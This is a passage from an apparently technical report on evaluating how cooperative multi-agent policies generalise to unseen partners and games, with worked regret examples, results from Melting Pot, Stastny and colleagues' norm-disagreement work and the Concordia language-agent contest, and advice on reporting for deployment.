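Here π is the trained policy, ε is its regret with partner z, and π* is the best policy with partner t.

| Trained policy: always cooperate | ε | Δ(π) | Δ(π*) | Bound | Actual regret |
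|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training with "always cooperate", test with tit-for-tat | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 2 |
| Training with tit-for-tat, test with "always cooperate" | 2 | 0 | 36 | 38 | 20 |

At least these bounds are below the maximum return of 50. But in the second row, π* is the policy that always defects, and Δ(π*) is 36 because it earns 50 with one partner and 14 with the other. Calculating Δ(π*) requires knowing how both partners respond to defection, which the recordings don't show. Recordings of the relevant responses are therefore still needed, even with a better distance.

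### Partners that learn, and human partners

A Melting Pot bot may react to other players during an episode, but it starts every episode with the same policy. Real partners may learn from one game to the next. Suppose a partner cooperates throughout its first game with a policy that always defects, then defects in every later game. If the policy earns 50 in the first game and 10 in each later one, it averages (50 + 19 × 10) / 20 = 12 over 20 games. A benchmark that resets the partner after each episode would give it a score of 50.

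To correct this, a researcher would have to let the partner keep learning between episodes and report how the return changes over the whole series. Running more episodes with the same fixed bot would not correct it. The test also needs a rule for how the partner learns, and a policy that does well with one rule may fail with another.

Human partners pose a further problem because nobody can write down their policies. The Concordia contest, a 2024 competition for agents built on language models, used background bots with strategies based on common patterns in human behaviour, such as naive altruism, stubbornness and conditional cooperation. Tests with these bots can show that an agent mishandles a stubborn partner, but not how often people are stubborn or what would make a particular person give way. Supporting a claim about human partners requires tests with people, preferably over several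 games, since people can also learn.

### Cooperative agents with incompatible conventions

Two agents can be willing to cooperate and still fail to do so. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) consider companies that train their agents separately and offline, then deploy them in the same environment. The companies may have different ideas of a fair agreement.

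The paper's main example is an asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky. If both players choose Bach, the first gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, neither gets anything. Bach gives the highest total, 5, while Stravinsky gives the worse-off player the most. Using a shared coin toss to pick between the two gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which have the highest product. Each of these three options follows from a reasonable principle, so a company cannot work out which option another company's agent will insist on.

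*Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, an earlier working draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues from March 2021, gives scores for a repeated version of the game. The agents learned a cooperative policy for their idea of fairness and a punishment policy to use against partners that departed from it. In the draft, self-play means pairing agents from the same training run, and cross-play means pairing agents from different runs. Each score is a per-step average over 40 runs.

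| Pair of agents | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both maximise the total, same run | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| Both maximise the total, different runs | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Both avoid inequality, same run or different runs | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One maximises the total, the other avoids inequality | 0.00 | 0.00 |

If a researcher held out only unseen partners from other runs of the total-maximising algorithm, the gap for player 1 would be 0.10. With an unseen partner that avoids inequality, the gap is 3.97, which is player 1's entire return. In that pairing, each agent treats the other's attempt at cooperation as a violation and punishes it.

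Such failures can also occur without an explicit disagreement about fairness. The draft reports tests of LOLA, an algorithm whose learners account for how their updates influence the other player's learning. Agents trained together earned 2.69 and 1.34 on average, but pairs from different runs earned about half as much (1.30 and 0.70). Separate runs had settled on different conventions. The prisoner's dilemma is a poor test for this problem because all the usual principles of fairness lead to mutual cooperation.

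Stastny and colleagues therefore propose agents that can follow more than one norm. In the draft's simplest version, each agent announces the norms it accepts, and the pair picks one at random from those they share. But a flexible agent is open to exploitation by one that announces only its favourite. These are player 1's payoffs:

| Player 1 accepts | Partner accepts only the highest total | Partner accepts only equality | Partner accepts both |
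|---|---|---|---|
| Only the highest total | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Both norms | 4 | 2 | 3 |

With an equal mix of the three partners, the flexible agent averages 3 and the inflexible one 2.67. Without the partner that accepts only equality, the ranking reverses, with the flexible agent averaging 3.5 and the inflexible one 4. A benchmark can therefore rank two methods correctly for its own partners but wrongly for a deployment with a different mix.

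### A new partner or a new game

A policy's good score with new partners on a known map is no evidence of how it will perform in a new game, where it may also have to infer what its actions do.

*Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* tries to test new partners and new games together, using six Melting Pot games. Its method, MRDG, keeps a pool of varied partners for training, looks up what other agents did in similar situations, and uses this to generate part of the learner's network. The paper compares MRDG with RPM, which trains with stored policies of varying skill; CSP, which classifies a partner and selects a matching policy; and ODITS, which infers a hidden summary of how its teammates behave. Each learner trained online for 500 million frames, and the results are means and standard deviations over four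 seeds.

| Test game | MRDG | RPM | CSP | ODITS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 34 ± 7 | 27 ± 5 | 26 ± 3 | 20 ± 8 |
| Clean Up | 233 ± 29 | 152 ± 43 | 87 ± 55 | 18 ± 31 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 12.3 ± 0.56 | 9.8 ± 1.37 | 6.1 ± 0.78 | 5.6 ± 2.07 |
| Stag Hunt | 14.6 ± 1.3 | 13.7 ± 2.2 | 2.6 ± 4.3 | 2.4 ± 0.5 |
| Pure Coordination | 0.75 ± 0.06 | 0.66 ± 0.13 | 0.18 ± 0.15 | 0.18 ± 0.05 |
| Rationalizable Coordination | 2.06 ± 0.25 | 1.65 ± 0.38 | 0.27 ± 0.08 | 0.17 ± 0.05 |

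MRDG has the highest mean in every game, though its lead over RPM in Stag Hunt is small compared with the variation between seeds. Varied partners seem to account for part of its performance, since without the pool its return fell from 14.6 to 7.9 in Stag Hunt and from 12.3 to 10.2 in the prisoner's dilemma.

It is less clear what the scores measure, because the paper describes the test in two ways. Its appendix describes training on five games and testing on the sixth. Its main text describes training on all six games and choosing one test scenario from each, which would mean new partners in familiar games. The table is evidence about transfer to a new game only if the appendix is right. Two of the six games are pure coordination games, in which the players' interests do not conflict.

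Readers cannot calculate a gap from the table because it omits returns from the training games. It also omits specialists, so readers cannot tell whether 233 in Clean Up is close to the best possible return. The paper assumes that the test partners cannot adapt, so its results do not extend to partners that learn.

### Language-model agents in the Concordia contest

The Concordia contest provides evidence from a different kind of agent, one built on a language model. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* reports that 25 teams submitted agents for five kinds of text-based game: haggling over fruit, choosing pubs with friends, deciding whether to strike, negotiating an alliance between villages and taking part in a reality show. Teams could write code for memory, calculation and prompts, but all the agents used the same model,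 Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters.

The contest's final test had 14 held-out scenarios. They used the same five kinds of game but changed the time, place, number of players and background players, which included some of the leading entries. It therefore tested new partners and new versions of familiar games more than entirely new games.

The average agent scored 0.426 on a scale where 0 is the lowest theoretically possible score in each scenario and 1 is the highest. Only five agents did significantly better than the organisers' "rational" baseline agent. Scores varied widely between scenarios, and the average in one scenario approached 0.9.

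The average score of 0.426 does not measure a generalisation gap, because the paper does not give matched development and test scores. Several participants reported markedly higher scores in the development phase, and the paper suggests that their agents may have overfitted to those scenarios. Even the best possible agent might not reach the theoretical maximum with those partners, so some of the 0.574 shortfall may not be regret.

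The organisers also tried to locate the agents' weaknesses by tagging each game with the abilities they expected it to require. They chose the tags before the contest, so they could not fit them to the results. The tags for persuasion, following conventions, negotiation, discouraging antisocial behaviour and coordination were each associated with a drop of 10 to 20 percentage points in the average agent's expected score.

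In the paper's list of the five games, only the pub game has the coordination tag and only the reality show has the tag for following conventions. Poor results in the pub game could therefore look like a weakness in coordination even if something else makes the game hard. To separate these causes, a researcher would have to vary the need for coordination within one game or require it in several.

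These results suggest that unfamiliar social situations are also difficult for agents that do not learn from recorded play. They are a poor guide to the size of the problem in current systems, since all the agents ran on the same small model from 2024. They also do not show how an offline method would perform under the same shift, because the teams designed their agents with feedback from live play.

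### What to report for a named deployment

Suppose a company wants to deploy robots trained on recordings in a warehouse where another company's robots already work. A published gap can inform this decision only if the report describes the test well enough to compare it with that warehouse.

| What the report must state | What the company needs to check |
|---|---|
| What changed between training and test, and what stayed the same | Whether the warehouse brings new partners, a new layout, new rules or several of these together |
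| Where the test partners came from and which conventions they follow | Whether the other company's robots give way in the same situations |
| Whether partners learn during or between episodes | Whether the other company will retrain its robots |
| Which partner responses the recordings contain | Whether they show what happens after a robot blocks an aisle, and how often |
| How many slots each group fills | Whether the new robots will be a minority or a majority |
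| The return and a reference return for every scenario | Whether a failure was avoidable, and with which partner it occurred |
| The partners' returns | Whether the new robots gain by delaying the others |

The company also has to know how common each kind of partner will be. If w_s is the share of deployment episodes that resemble test scenario s, the expected return in deployment is

J_deployment(π) = Σ_s w_s · J(π, s)

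A benchmark usually gives all its test scenarios equal weight. Suppose a policy earns 42 on average in training and 40, 40 and 4 in three test scenarios, each with a different kind of partner. The average test return is 28, so the published gap is 14. If partners of the third kind make up 1% of the deployment, the shortfall relative to training is about 2.4. If they make up 80%, it is 30.8. A company can calculate this from the per-scenario returns, but not from the published gap alone.

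The formula applies only to partners that resemble those in the test. If the other company's robots follow a convention that no test partner used, no choice of weights will represent them. The company deploying the new policy then needs a trial with those robots, or recordings that show how they respond to the new policy's likely actions. It has to repeat the test whenever those robots' policy changes, even if its own robots and the warehouse stay the same.
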